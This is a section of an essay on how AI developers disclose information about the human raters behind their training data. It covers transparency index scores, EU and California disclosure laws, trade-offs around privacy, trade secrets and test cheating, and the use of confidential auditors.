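The three questions about people belong to a group of 12 about acquiring data, and scores for the whole group partly show how companies did on the three. IBM earned all 12 points, so it earned all three. AI21 Labs earned 11, so it earned at least two of the three. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI earned none, and OpenAI's only point was for describing its web crawler, so at least 4 of the 13 companies earned nothing for disclosure about human data. The group scores aren't enough to determine how the other seven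 did.

A good score on these questions also needs careful interpretation. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that many developers remained opaque about data labour, even though companies had released new information about it that year. In some cases, the new information was that a company used no human labour. Such statements are useful, but readers learn nothing from them about the raters at companies that do use human labour.

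SOMO, a Dutch organisation that investigates multinational companies, reports that AI companies rarely disclose whether their own staff or an intermediary does the data work. When they don't, outsiders don't know which company to ask about how the workers are paid or selected.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act refers to labelling most explicitly in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Developers of these systems must document their labelling procedures where relevant. Developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must document where their training data came from and how they obtained, selected and cleaned it. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, includes a form on which these developers also describe the methods and resources used to annotate data.

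Regulators can request this documentation, but developers don't have to publish it. Wan and colleagues note that the Code only encourages developers to consider making some of it public.

Developers must publish a summary of the data behind each general-purpose model, using a template that groups data by source, such as public datasets, licensed material, web pages, user data and synthetic data. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and penalties became possible a year later. The template has no fields for raters' pay, selection or instructions. Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* criticises "significant shortcomings" in the template but describes it as the best available chance to see what goes into leading models. Wan and colleagues expect the summaries to improve companies' scores on training data. Because the template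 requires so little information about raters, however, those scores could rise while scores on human data stay the same.

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training datasets online. The summary must describe the types of data points, which for labelled data means the types of labels. A developer could meet this requirement by writing that its preference data records which of two responses a person chose. The law doesn't require the developer to disclose who that person was, what instructions they followed or what they earned.

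### Privacy, trade secrets and cheating

Publishing raters' backgrounds can identify them, especially in a small pool. Even the most common nationalities in InstructGPT's survey probably had only four people each. If OpenAI had followed the common precaution of hiding groups with fewer than five people, it would have had to remove every nationality from the results. But privacy is a weak reason to withhold instructions, pass marks, pay rates or agreement rates, because these don't identify anyone.

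Developers have a better argument for keeping their data and instructions from competitors, which is that both are expensive to produce. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000, which might run for six weeks, as fairly small. Teams often throw out more of the early batches than of later ones because they are still working out with the vendor what they want. A competitor with the final instructions could avoid some of that expense.

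However, comparisons lose value as models change, so a developer would give up much less by releasing old ones than new ones. Instructions stay useful for longer, but they are hard to keep secret when several hundred people work on a project, as they did on Katya's. A competitor would gain very little from learning that a project had 40 raters who agreed with each other 73% of the time.

Disclosure could also help candidates cheat on screening tests. Someone guessing on Lyu and colleagues' ten-pair test would pass about 1% of the time, but 19% of the time if five answers had leaked. Developers should keep test items secret while using them, but they can describe a test without giving away the answers. Meta published the number of questions and the pass marks for its tests, which wouldn't help a candidate who was guessing. Developers can also publish items after they retire them.

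Google's concern about poisoned data could also apply to raters. Someone who knew which vendor a developer used could apply for a job there and deliberately give bad ratings. The risk is greater when a few people do most of the work. In a project like WebGPT, one dishonest rater might affect a tenth of the data. This risk is a reason to withhold raters' names and possibly the vendor's name, which developers are asked to disclose for the transparency index. It is a much weaker reason to withhold instructions or agreement rates.

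### Disclosure to auditors only

Developers could give auditors confidential access to material that they don't want to publish. An auditor could read the full instructions, recalculate rater agreement from the original choices, check whether a few people supplied most of the data, and publish only the findings. European regulators' right to request documentation is a limited version of this.

Outside reviewers already assess vendors. Fairwork (2025), a research project based at the University of Oxford, scored Sama against a set of principles for the treatment of AI workers and published the results with a summary of changes Sama had made. A good score wouldn't show that a vendor's raters make good judgements. An audit of preference data would need additional tests, such as having new raters judge a sample of the same pairs.

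The 2025 index gives a point to companies that name an independent organisation with direct access to their training data. IBM earned this point, and the published results show that Writer is the only other company that could have.

Auditing has limits even when companies agree to it. Partnership on AI argues that private disclosures alone can't create the trust and accountability that public transparency allows. Its argument is about the effects of AI models on society, but the same reasoning applies to raters, since the public would have to trust both the auditor and the company that chose the auditor. Auditors may also look only for problems they already know about, whereas a public release like HH-RLHF lets many researchers investigate their own questions.

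An auditor who reads only a company's documents can miss what happens during the work. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, describes a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Of those who responded, 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. More than half of the workers given an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey covers many kinds of data work, so the figures may differ for people who compare chatbot answers. But a developer's records could show that every rater received training and a time allowance without revealing that either was inadequate. An auditor would have to interview raters to find out, and many may be reluctant to talk. AWU-CWA and TechEquity want workers to be able to organise without fear of violating restrictive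 non-disclosure agreements, and raters would need similar protection to speak freely to an auditor.
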